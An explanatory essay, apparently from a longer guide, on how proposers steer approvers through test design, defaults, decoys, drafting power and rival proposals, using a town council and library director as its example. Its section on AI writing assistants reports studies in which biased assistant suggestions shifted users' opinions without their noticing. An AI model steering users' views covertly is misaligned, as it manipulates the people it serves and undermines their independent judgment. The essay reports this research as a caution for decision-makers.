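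No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions, because only 30 defendants are guilty and at least half of those the judge convicts must be guilty for her to accept the evidence. In general, if a share p of defendants is guilty and the judge requires a probability of guilt of at least t, which is higher than p, the prosecutor can get at most a share p/t of defendants convicted. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions, but neither fact gives her a reason to acquit someone who matches.

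With the blood test, the judge is right in 70 cases, because she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. She would also be right in 70 if she had no information and acquitted everyone. An approver who understands the test can't do worse with it than without it, since she can always ignore the result. But the judge gains nothing from the blood test either, whereas a DNA test would have made her right every time. The blood test matters a great deal to the defendants, because 30 innocent people are convicted instead of 30 guilty people going free.

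A judge who thinks convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty will demand more certainty before convicting. The table shows the most convictions the prosecutor can obtain from such a judge.

| Probability of guilt the judge requires | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75 | 45 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

Matthew Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits from designing the test when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate her aversion. If he designs the test for a judge who requires a 50% probability of guilt to convict, but she requires 60%, she convicts nobody.

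The table also suggests that an approver gets better evidence by being harder to satisfy. If a judge who would convict at a 50% probability of guilt could commit to requiring 90%, she would be right in about 97 cases instead of 70. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if she could commit to acquitting whenever any doubt remained, the prosecutor would reveal everything. Such a commitment is hard to keep, because a judge who sees evidence that makes guilt 80% likely will want to convict. Requiring certainty can also do harm when even the best available test leaves some doubt, because the approver would then reject every proposal, including the good ones.

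### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that the prosecutor commits himself. He chooses the test before he knows what it will show, the judge knows which test he chose, and he reports the result truthfully even if it hurts his case. Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples where this is roughly true. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone.

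The prosecutor doesn't have to promise to reveal the test result if he can't falsify it and the judge knows which test he ran. In a review of this research, Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is then the same as under full commitment. The judge takes silence to mean that the test went badly, so the prosecutor gains nothing by withholding the result, an effect known as unravelling.

That reasoning fails if the proposer can keep a test secret. Suppose 30 of every 100 new services the director proposes are worth having, and a consultant's survey endorses all of these and, on average, 30 of the other 70. The director secretly commissions two surveys of each proposal and shows the council only a favourable one. If the two surveys' mistakes are independent, about 47 of the 70 bad proposals will get at least one endorsement. A council that believes there was only one survey will approve 77 proposals,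 of which 30 are good. It will decide only 53 of the 100 cases correctly, compared with 70 if it had refused everything. The guarantee that information can't hurt the approver therefore depends on her knowing how the proposer obtained it. A council that suspects a second survey should refuse all 100 proposals, since most of the endorsed ones are bad, but the town then loses the 30 good ones.

The prosecutor also has to know how common guilt is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all ran the most effective investigation, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 20% of all defendants are guilty. But the share could be close to 70% if every convicted defendant and nearly half of the acquitted ones were guilty. A new director who has seen only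 the council's past votes has the same problem. To be safe, she may choose a more revealing test than she would if she knew what the council believed.

Finally, the judge has only two choices, and this helps the prosecutor. She acquits a defendant who is 30% likely to be guilty as well as one who is certainly innocent, so the prosecutor loses nothing by clearing 40 people completely. This changes if the approver can choose any amount. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a politician who sets a policy at whatever level she thinks best and a lobbyist who can fund a study beforehand. Suppose, similarly, that the council grants the library whatever budget it believes is right. If the budget the director wants rises by more than 50 cents for every extra dollar the town should spend, she does best to commission a study that reveals everything. If it rises by less, she does best to commission none. A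 study that reveals only part of the truth is not her best choice in either case.

Real studies often differ from this example. Kamenica and Gentzkow note the common observation that industry-funded studies produce results more favourable to the industry than independent ones do. They suggest this may be because the audience is not fully rational, because sponsors cannot commit to leaving the results unaltered, or because sponsors' interests differ from those in the example. An approver has reason to worry about the first two.

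### Whether people use commitment as predicted

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) tested the role of commitment with 384 students at New York University. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. Before seeing the ball, the sender publicly chose a plan stating how often she would send each message for each colour. She then saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. The message followed the public plan rather than the revised one with 20%, 80% or 100% probability, depending on the version. Senders could lie about the colour in half of the versions and could only reveal or withhold it in the rest.

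If the rules bind the sender to her plan, she should use the prosecutor's strategy with different numbers, saying "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. The receiver then guesses red two-thirds of the time, although only a third of the balls are red.

The researchers scored each plan by how closely a perfectly reasoning receiver's guesses would follow the ball's colour, from 0 for a useless plan to 1 for a fully revealing one. When the message followed the public plan 80% of the time and senders could lie, the public plans scored 0.43 and the secret revisions 0.02. Senders who had seen a blue ball and could depart from their public plan usually tried to convince the receiver it was red. When senders could only withhold the colour, the public plans scored 0.83 and the revisions 0.99, because senders who had seen a red ball wanted to prove it. As the theory predicts, commitment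 led proposers to reveal more when they could lie, but let them reveal less when they could only withhold evidence.

The theory was less accurate about how much information receivers would get. It predicted that when senders had to keep to their plans, receivers would learn the same amount whether or not lying was possible, since senders could achieve the same result either way. But receivers learned more when senders couldn't lie. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness". Some senders behaved as if nobody would hold them to their plans, so they revealed everything when they couldn't lie and very little when they could. The gap is a reason to make evidence hard to falsify even where proposers already commit to their tests in advance. It also suggests that not every director would think of the prosecutor's strategy, although one who hires a consultant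 to design her surveys may not need to.

### Choosing and recording the tests

The council can take away much of the director's advantage by choosing the tests itself. She probably knows more about which tests are possible, so the council can ask her to list them and say how likely a bad proposal would be to pass each one. The librarian of another town could check the list. If the director has already chosen the evidence, the council should seek a second opinion when the first result barely persuades it. The prosecutor's strategy leaves the approver exactly undecided, and Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little extra information is then valuable to the approver.

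Registering each survey before it begins prevents the director from presenting the better of two surveys as the only one. She could file a plan with the town clerk that lists the questions, the number of people she will ask, the closing date and the result that would count against her proposal. Someone should also check the report against the plan, because filing a plan does not commit the director to it if she can still change the questions halfway through.

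Registering tests is not enough if unfavourable results then go unreported. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what medical journals had published about them. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the outcome look positive. Doctors who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA counted 51%. The council should therefore require a result from every registered survey, including any that the director abandoned, and have the survey company send it directly to the clerk.

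The council can also announce what evidence it expects with each kind of proposal and say that it will assume the worst about anything missing. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure similarly recommends that policymakers help consumers understand what a company's silence means. The rule is harsh on a director whose visitor counter really did break. The council can avoid most such cases by having the town's own staff keep routine records such as visitor counts, so that everyone knows whether a record exists. It should also try to find out the missing figures later and compare them with what it had assumed, since many receivers in Jin and colleagues' study were too trusting without such feedback.

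## How the options are laid out

Suppose the library director now reports every survey and offers the council three plans for opening hours. She still decides which plan is ticked by default, which one comes first and what appears next to it. A councillor with firm views would choose the same plan whatever the layout, but the layout would change many people's choices.

### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if the approver does nothing. The approver can replace a default just by picking another option, but can't change the reversion point that way, which is the legal result of a refusal.

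*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large American company that changed the default for its 401(k), a retirement plan that employees pay into from their wages. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically at 3% of pay, and they could opt out or change the rate at any time. Among employees with 3 to 15 months in the job, participation was 86% under the new system, compared with 37% for those who joined the year before.

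The default also held some savers back. Of the participants who joined under the new system, 76% contributed exactly 3% of pay, a rate that only 11% of the earlier group's participants had picked. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Average saving across everyone, including those who paid nothing, rose only from about 2.7% to 3.8% of pay.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published a comparison of organ donor rules in 2003. In four European countries where people had to register as donors, between 4% and 28% had registered. In the countries that presumed consent unless people objected, at least 86% counted as donors. The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people.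 Families can still object, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to use the organs. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, describes presumed consent as one factor among many.

Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults work. Changing a default takes effort, people may read it as advice, and they may treat it as their starting point, so giving it up feels like a loss. Effort can't be the whole explanation. In an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein, people could change an imaginary donor status with one click, yet 82% were donors when that was the default and only 42% when it wasn't. With no default, 79% chose to be donors, so most of the gap came from the non-donor default.

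*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no decisions, making an option the default raised the share choosing it by 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely, with ten sets showing no clear effect and two showing a negative one. Defaults had a larger effect when their design suggested that the option was recommended or already in place. The effort needed to opt out made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Governments sometimes make opting out much harder. Chile once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

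These studies mostly measure people's initial choices. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. Extrapolating from the first year, as earlier research did, suggests that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. The estimate falls to 0.6% when it includes what happened later. Employees without the default gradually raised their own contributions, and people who changed jobs withdrew 42% of their balances and often lost part of their employer's contribution. Many employees also rejected the automatic increases. In a wider sample of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first one. Acceptance is higher in some other data, about 63% in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, but even at that rate the long-run effect stays well below the earlier estimates.

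A default therefore has much less effect when people have years to reconsider. A council that votes on the library's hours once a year has fewer chances to undo a default's effect than an employee who can change her contribution every month.

### Decoys

A proposer can also add an option that she doesn't expect anyone to choose. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) showed how this can work. In one of its examples, reproduced in Columbia University lecture slides (2019), people chose between two beers.

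| | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Beer A | $1.80 | 50 |
| Beer B | $2.60 | 70 |
| Beer C, added later | $1.80 | 40 |

When people could choose only between beers A and B, 43% chose A and 57% chose B. Adding beer C, which costs the same as A but is worse, raised A's share, even though nobody had a reason to buy C. C is a decoy, an option that is clearly inferior to one of the others but not to both. It gives people an easy comparison in A's favor, whereas B is better than C in one way and worse in another. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) describes a similar test in which a decoy raised the share of people choosing the more expensive paper shredder from 21% to 36%.

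The director could use the same trick. If she wants 40 hours a week for $400,000 and the council is tempted by 30 hours for $300,000, she can add a decoy plan for 38 hours at $420,000. The decoy can help her even if every councillor rejects it, whereas in the setter model, a director who knows the council's limit gains nothing by offering another option.

Decoys have proved much less reliable when options aren't presented as tables of numbers, the usual format in laboratory studies. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies for *The Limits of Attraction*. The decoy worked in four of the five studies that described the options with numbers alone, and in two of the five that added pictures or words to the numbers. It worked in none of the 27 where people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number.

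In one experiment, Frederick and colleagues asked people to choose between a better television for $503 and a worse one for $350. When a rating out of ten described the picture quality, adding a much worse set for $339 as a decoy raised the share choosing the $350 set from 33% to 57%. When photographs showed the picture quality instead, the decoy lowered that share from 53% to 35%. In a larger repeat, the decoy again raised the share with ratings but not with photographs, and the fall did not recur. They also failed to reproduce a result from Dan Ariely's bestseller *Predictably Irrational*, in which a decoy raised an option's share from 32% to 84%.

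Huber and colleagues replied in 2014 that a decoy works only under certain conditions. For instance, people must notice that it is inferior and must not already have a strong preference. Jennifer Trueblood and others have found decoy effects in simple visual judgments. But when Anna Trendl and colleagues tried to meet all the conditions using real films in 2021, they found no effect. Castillo reproduced the effect with gambles for real money, though it was smaller than in earlier studies.

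This is less reassuring for councillors than for shoppers, because budget papers usually describe plans in the kind of table where decoys work. A councillor who has visited the library on a crowded Saturday can draw on that experience as well as the table.

### The middle, the top and the length of the list

An extra option can change what people choose even if it isn't worse than any of the others. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a better one at $240. When a third, even better camera was offered at $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the cheapest. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that officials leave a president with one real option by placing it between nuclear war and surrender.

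Choosing the middle can be sensible if the range shows what is normal. A councillor who doesn't know how long libraries are usually open might avoid both the shortest and the longest hours on the list. But the director picked the range. If she wants 50 hours, she can offer 40, 50 and 70, and if she wants 40, she can offer 20, 40 and 50.

The order of the options matters too, even when everyone votes only once. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant reported in 2013 that candidates listed first on the ballot for California city councils and school boards won four to five percentage points more often than they would have if order made no difference. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai found in 2008 that the top position helped all kinds of candidates in California's primaries, but in general elections they could detect a benefit only for minor parties. Voters seem to rely less on the order when they can see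 a familiar party label.

A long list of options may lead people to put off choosing. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of adding options was close to zero, with wide variation. A director who likes the present hours might still try sending the council twenty alternatives, since the present hours stay in place until the council decides.

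### How large are these effects?

Defaults and changes of layout are examples of nudges, techniques that steer people without forbidding any option or greatly changing what it costs. *RCTs to Scale* (Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, 2022) compared trials of nudges published in academic journals with 126 trials by two American teams that test nudges for government agencies. On average, the nudges in the published trials raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points. Those in the government trials, which covered 23 million people and included the failures, raised it by 1.4 points.

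DellaVigna and Linos attributed much of the gap to journals' preference for clear positive results, which matters most when studies are small. Suppose a trial compares two groups of 200 people, about half of whom would say yes anyway. The difference between the groups must reach about 10 percentage points before researchers can rule out chance by the usual standard. If journals publish only trials that meet this threshold, every published effect will be at least that large, even if the true effect is one point.

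Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed over 200 nudge studies whose average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate size. After they adjusted for publication bias, the average fell to 0.04, which is almost nothing.

Neither result shows that defaults fail. Hardly any of the government trials changed a default; most tested letters, emails and other messages. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for the category that includes defaults, and the results varied so much that some nudges may work well while the average nudge does not. Jachimowicz and colleagues found signs that studies with larger effects were missing from their own collection, the opposite of the usual problem, but they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. The pension studies are better evidence because they use company records on everyone the policy covered. An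 approver should expect a default to have a substantial effect on a quick decision, and be much less confident about the effects of decoys or rearranged lists.

Most of this research concerns private, often minor decisions. Councillors discuss their choices in public and may have to defend them, so the averages are at best a rough guide to how a council will behave.

### Which approvers are most exposed

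Time pressure can make defaults stronger. White and colleagues (2021) varied how long people had to decide in four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. According to *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults that favoured taking an action gained an advantage when time was short, but had little or no effect when people had longer. A director who brings forty contracts to a two-hour meeting therefore has two advantages, since the councillors can't investigate the contracts and are more likely to accept whatever the form suggests.

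People who have not thought about a decision, or don't much mind how it turns out, have little reason to reject a suggestion. Before automatic enrolment, participation in the retirement plan at the company Madrian and Shea studied ranged from 13% to 68% across pay groups. Afterwards it ranged from 80% to 95%, so the default had raised participation by far the most in the groups where it had been lowest.

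Experience with a subject can make people less susceptible to how options are presented. Åsa Löfgren and colleagues (2012) let environmental economists registering for a conference decide whether to pay to offset the emissions from their travel. The default made no significant difference. But expertise doesn't help much when the choice seems trivial. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues (2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers for a mostly professional audience. The paper listed first was about 30% more likely to be read and later cited, although its position was unrelated to its quality.

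Distrust also weakens defaults, since people are less likely to follow advice from someone whose aims they suspect. A council that has worked well with its director for years may therefore be more influenced by the defaults she sets than one that has just quarrelled with her.

### Choosing without the layout's help

The councillors should write down what they want before they see the plans. Each could state the fewest hours she would accept and the most she would pay for an extra hour. If she waits until she has seen the plans, she may adjust her standards to suit one she already likes. In experiments by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), people choosing a police chief gave more weight to whichever qualifications the male candidate had. Those who committed to their criteria beforehand did not favour him.

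The clerk can then remove any plan that is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one. In the director's list, this removes the 38-hour plan, because the 40-hour plan offers more hours for less money. Extreme plans may remain, because they may be better than the others in some way. To help the council judge them, the clerk could add a column showing what each extra hour costs compared with the next shortest plan, and the council could ask for one plan beyond each end of the director's range. The column can still mislead. Frederick and colleagues describe three cars, where the second costs $1,000 more than the first for each extra mile per gallon, and the third costs $7,000 more than the second for a single extra mile per gallon. The third car makes the second look like a bargain, but a buyer who values an extra mile per gallon at $500 should still choose the first.

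Shuffling the plans separately for each councillor keeps any one plan from being at the top of everyone's list. Each councillor may still lean towards the plan she sees first, but these leanings will no longer all favour the director's choice. The clerk should also remove labels such as "recommended" from the list and put the director's advice in a separate note. The councillors read this note after making a provisional choice, so they still benefit from what the director knows.

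Finally, the form should have no box already ticked, and the council should vote separately on anything important instead of passing it in a batch that goes through unless somebody objects. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) studied a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up unprompted, although the company had not suggested an answer. Requiring a choice takes time, however, and some people will be undecided. When Virginia asked drivers whether they wanted to be organ donors, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. Councillors should be able to say so too, and if most of them do, the council should postpone the vote instead of adopting the director's plan by default.

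## Who writes the text

Once the councillors have chosen a plan, someone has to turn it into a text with definitions, conditions and exceptions. If the director does this, she makes many small decisions that the council never discussed, and the council approves them all with one vote.

### One limit, two drafts

Suppose the council agrees that the director can spend up to $50,000 without asking. Both of these clauses fit that summary:

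- Draft A: "The director may approve any purchase of up to $50,000."
- Draft B: "The director may approve contracts with a supplier if the full value of all those signed in a year is at most $50,000."

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| A van for $40,000 | Director decides | Director decides |
| A $180,000 computer system, in four orders of $45,000 from one company | Director decides | Council decides |
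| A five-year photocopier lease at $15,000 a year | Unclear | Council decides |

Draft A doesn't mention leases, so someone has to decide whether a lease counts as a purchase. The director will usually decide first, because she signs the lease.

A councillor who reads Draft A has to think of the split order herself, ask for the change, explain it without seeming to accuse the director of anything, and win over a majority, some of whom may want a change of their own in return. If Draft B had come first, the director would have had to ask for a change instead.

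People are also bad at noticing what a text leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Some people saw a version that left out several major causes. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 39% of failures to those causes, so the category "all other problems" should have grown by that much in the shorter version, but it rose only from about 8% to 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

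### A single text at Camp David

A mediator can use the first draft to bring hostile parties together. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, devised a method for this, and Simmons traces its history in *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text*. The mediator writes a draft and asks each side what is wrong with it, without asking either to accept it or write its own. The mediator then revises the draft, repeats the process, and asks for a yes or no only when no further improvement seems possible.

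President Jimmy Carter used the method in September 1978 with Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* reproduces Carter's own draft on the Sinai peninsula. He first wrote that Israeli forces would withdraw east of a line from near El Arish to Ras Muhammad between six and nine months after a peace treaty, then changed "six" to "three". The final agreement contains almost the same sentence.

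Carter's advisers had less success with a second text, on the wider Arab–Israeli conflict, which went through some twenty versions. A member of the American team writes in The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40* that early drafts made "peace for withdrawal", the principle of UN Resolution 242, the basis of any agreement on each front. Begin got this changed so that the resolution would be a basis for negotiations, but not necessarily for an agreement. To him, this meant he had made no commitment to give up the West Bank. Sadat's advisers understood the difference, but Sadat paid little attention to it. Although the Americans did the drafting throughout, Begin won the change because he read closely and was willing to refuse.

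The accords omitted one important promise. Carter believed Begin had agreed to stop building settlements in the West Bank for about a year, but Begin's letter offered only three months. Carter rejected the letter, then became absorbed in a quarrel over Jerusalem. By the time Begin sent the same letter again, the day after the talks ended, the leaders had signed the accords.

Miller (2020), in *Lost in the Woods*, compares this summit with the failed one of July 2000, where he was a US negotiator. Carter kept control of his text, while President Clinton's team had no text of its own and let the Israelis amend a paper on the fourth day. But Miller also thinks the two sides in 2000 were too far apart for any agreement, so the comparison can't show how much the text mattered. Historians of the 1978 summit rely heavily on memoirs because, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*,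 nobody has found official records of the American team's internal discussions.

### The Security Council's penholders

In the UN Security Council, the member that drafts resolutions on a subject and leads the negotiations is called the penholder. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site, members took turns drafting more spontaneously until about 2003, when the same countries began to keep the role on a subject for years. These were mostly France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which appointed themselves.

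Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) finds that these three countries hold or share the pen on 34 of the 45 active agenda items. According to its list, 28 of the 44 resolutions adopted in 2025 had one of the three as sole penholder, and another nine had one of them as co-penholder.

The Council's ten elected members, who serve for two years, object that they see drafts too late. The three main penholders have often agreed a first draft with China and Russia before showing it to anyone else. When a peacekeeping mission is up for renewal, the vote usually comes two to three weeks after the first full draft. Some penholders prefer to keep this period short because extra time lets others raise difficult issues. The old mandate's expiry date adds pressure to accept the draft. Elected members also chair the committees that oversee sanctions, but only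 three chairs have ever been co-penholders on the subject they supervise.

A drafter can leave out points that other members want included, as the United States did in a Security Council resolution on Ukraine in February 2025. It wrote the text alone, although it officially shared responsibility for drafting with Slovenia. The resolution called for a swift end to the war without mentioning Russia's full-scale invasion or reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity. It passed with ten votes, and the Council's five European members abstained. They objected to the omissions, but voting against the resolution would have meant opposing a call for peace.

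Drafting a resolution gives members much less influence over the outcome when another member can veto it. In March 2024 the elected members of the UN Security Council jointly wrote a resolution for a ceasefire in Gaza during Ramadan, which the Council adopted. They then drafted three more resolutions on Gaza. Each won 14 of the 15 votes, but the United States vetoed all three.

The three main penholders say they keep the pen because of their experience and staff, and elected members do lose much of their knowledge every two years. Since 2023 the Council's guidance has said that any member should have the opportunity to hold or share the pen. But the three still choose whom to share it with, and Security Council Report says they often choose members who already agree with them. A smaller country may then put its name on a draft it did little to write.

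### The European Commission's proposals

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of Ministers, which represents national governments, can amend its drafts but rarely start from their own.

Lawmakers can change a proposal a great deal. The European Commission proposed the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in 2012, and members of Parliament put forward nearly 4,000 amendments. The draft let the Commission add further rules in 26 places, and the final law of 2016 kept only two of these powers. But the law still has the draft's eleven chapters, on the same subjects and in the same order, so lawmakers changed the rules more than the subjects they covered.

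Parliament's influence also depends on its bargaining position. Kardasheva studied 1,465 proposals from 1999 to 2007 and found that Parliament got more of what it wanted when it negotiated several matters as a package. It also gained when it could delay a law that required only consultation with Parliament, or when the Council was impatient to pass a law that required Parliament's consent.

In *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, Tsebelis (1994) argued that a procedure introduced in 1987 could give Parliament itself a drafter's advantage. If the Commission accepted Parliament's amendments, the governments could adopt them by a qualified majority (well above half the votes) but could change them only unanimously.

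Suppose five governments are deciding how strict a pollution standard should be, and four of them must agree to adopt it. The present standard is 0, and the governments' ideal standards are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. Parliament wants 100. If each government prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal, Parliament can get 80, because the government that wants 40 likes 80 as much as 0 and the three that want stricter standards prefer 80. The governments can't lower the figure, because all five must agree to amend it and the one that wants 80 will refuse. If four votes were enough to amend, the other four governments would bring it down to 60 or less.

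Moser (1996) replied in *The European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* that this analysis was either incomplete or wrong about the voting rules, and that an accurate model changes the results considerably. One possible reason for doubt is that the governments in the example also needed unanimity to change the Commission's original proposal, so a Commission that wanted 80 could have proposed it at the start. Parliament's amendment matters mainly if the Commission has since changed its mind.

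The EU has since replaced that procedure with co-decision, which requires both Parliament and the Council to approve a law. If they can't agree, a joint committee negotiates a text. König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) point out that this committee becomes an agenda setter, because both bodies must accept or reject its text without amending it.

### Model bills in American states

American state legislators often introduce bills written by companies, campaign groups or think tanks. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model bills from such groups. They found more than 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that copied a model almost entirely, and more than 2,100 of those had become law. These are probably undercounts, because the software could only find copies of models the journalists had collected.

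Some sponsors don't closely read the text they copy. In 2011 a Florida legislator introduced a resolution calling for lower corporate taxes. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed group, had written the resolution, and its mission statement was still in the text. The legislator withdrew the resolution and resubmitted it without that sentence.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that legislators relied more on this group's models when they had less experience, time and staff. But copying isn't always a sign of weak scrutiny. States deliberately adopt the same commercial code so that companies can trade across state lines under similar rules. A legislator should worry more about a model bill if she can't find out who wrote it or what they stand to gain.

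### Governments that draft with AI

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation plans to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from an idea to White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect or even very good.

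At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He asked it to write a notice of a proposed regulation. The result looked convincing, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the legal code. The presenter expected staff to catch such errors, and one employee took this to mean that the staff's job would be proofreading.

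Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, thought the tools were worth trying, but with a lot of scepticism. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left to notice what a draft omits. By the time of the report, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it.

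The United Arab Emirates has a broader plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would map all the country's laws, track their daily effects and suggest updates, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*. The government expects to produce legislation up to 70% faster. Under a government white paper described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, humans would set the limits within which AI drafts new laws, and the drafts would then be reviewed.

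Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* gives a qualified defence of the plan, which some critics feared could go "horribly wrong", and notes that other countries already use AI to write legislation. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, had asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacements. He told reporters that ChatGPT had added a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter and an exemption from water bills if the city missed it. He liked both ideas, but neither he nor any other councillor had thought of them.

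### Assistants that change the writer's mind

An approver might try to regain control by writing part of the text herself, but if she uses an AI assistant, it may influence her too. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. A separate group of 500 people judged that their posts leaned towards the assistant's view. Their own answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

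Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice that the assistant was biased or had influenced them. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote had more effect than similar arguments they only read. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. The researchers surveyed participants straight after the writing, so the experiments can't show how long the change lasts. An official with firm views may also be harder to sway than a volunteer.

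The influence of suggested text has limits. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) tested single-word suggestions that went against gender stereotypes. These suggestions sometimes led people to write less stereotyped stories, but stereotyped stories were still more common. The paper also cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions may influence opinions more, a reason for more care with an assistant that writes whole paragraphs.

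Switching to another company's assistant may not help much. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with nearly 2.5 million writing requests on 212 political issues and found strikingly similar biases across models on most issues.

### Rules for drafting

The council should write its instructions before anyone drafts the text. British government departments similarly send written instructions to the specialist lawyers who draft their bills. For the spending limit, the council could state its purpose, "we want to see any large or long commitment in advance", and list a few test cases, such as the split order and the lease. It can then check what the clause does in each case. Councillors should write these instructions without an AI assistant, since a warning won't stop its suggestions from influencing them.

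The drafter should mark every change, including deletions, both from the existing rules and from the previous draft. The US House of Representatives requires its committees to show how a bill would alter existing law. Without such a comparison, a councillor may not notice that a new spending rule omits the old rule's sentence on leases.

Each clause should also come with a short reason that refers to the instructions. If the director can't link a clause to anything the council asked for, it may still be a good idea, but the council should discuss it separately, as Porto Alegre's could have done with the free water. The reason is the drafter's own account of the clause, so councillors still have to compare it with the clause's wording.

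The council should ask a second person to draft the definitions from the same instructions without seeing the first draft. If one draft defines a purchase as a single order and the other as everything bought from a supplier in a year, the council has found a choice it needs to make. Doing this for a whole budget would take too long, but a few terms usually determine who needs permission and for what.

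## Adding a rival proposer

Most of the remedies so far leave the library director as the only proposer. If someone else can also put a budget to the council, the director may lose much of her advantage even if no other rule changes. How much she loses depends on what the rival wants and on whether the council can tell which of them is right.

### A counter-offer to the budget

In the earlier example, the library director wanted $1.6 million and the council's median member wanted $1 million. The director got $1.4 million because a refusal would have left the library with $600,000. In this version, the town's finance officer, who wants to spend $800,000, sees the director's figure and submits her own. The council then adopts whichever figure its median member prefers, or refuses both.

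| Director asks for | Finance officer's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 million | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| $1.1 million | just over $900,000 | just over $900,000 |
| $1 million | none that can win | $1 million |

If the director asks for more than $1 million, the officer can win by proposing a figure below $1 million that is slightly closer to it than hers. The director therefore does best to ask for $1 million, the council's ideal. She would do the same even if a refusal closed the library, because the council no longer has to choose between her figure and the reversion point.

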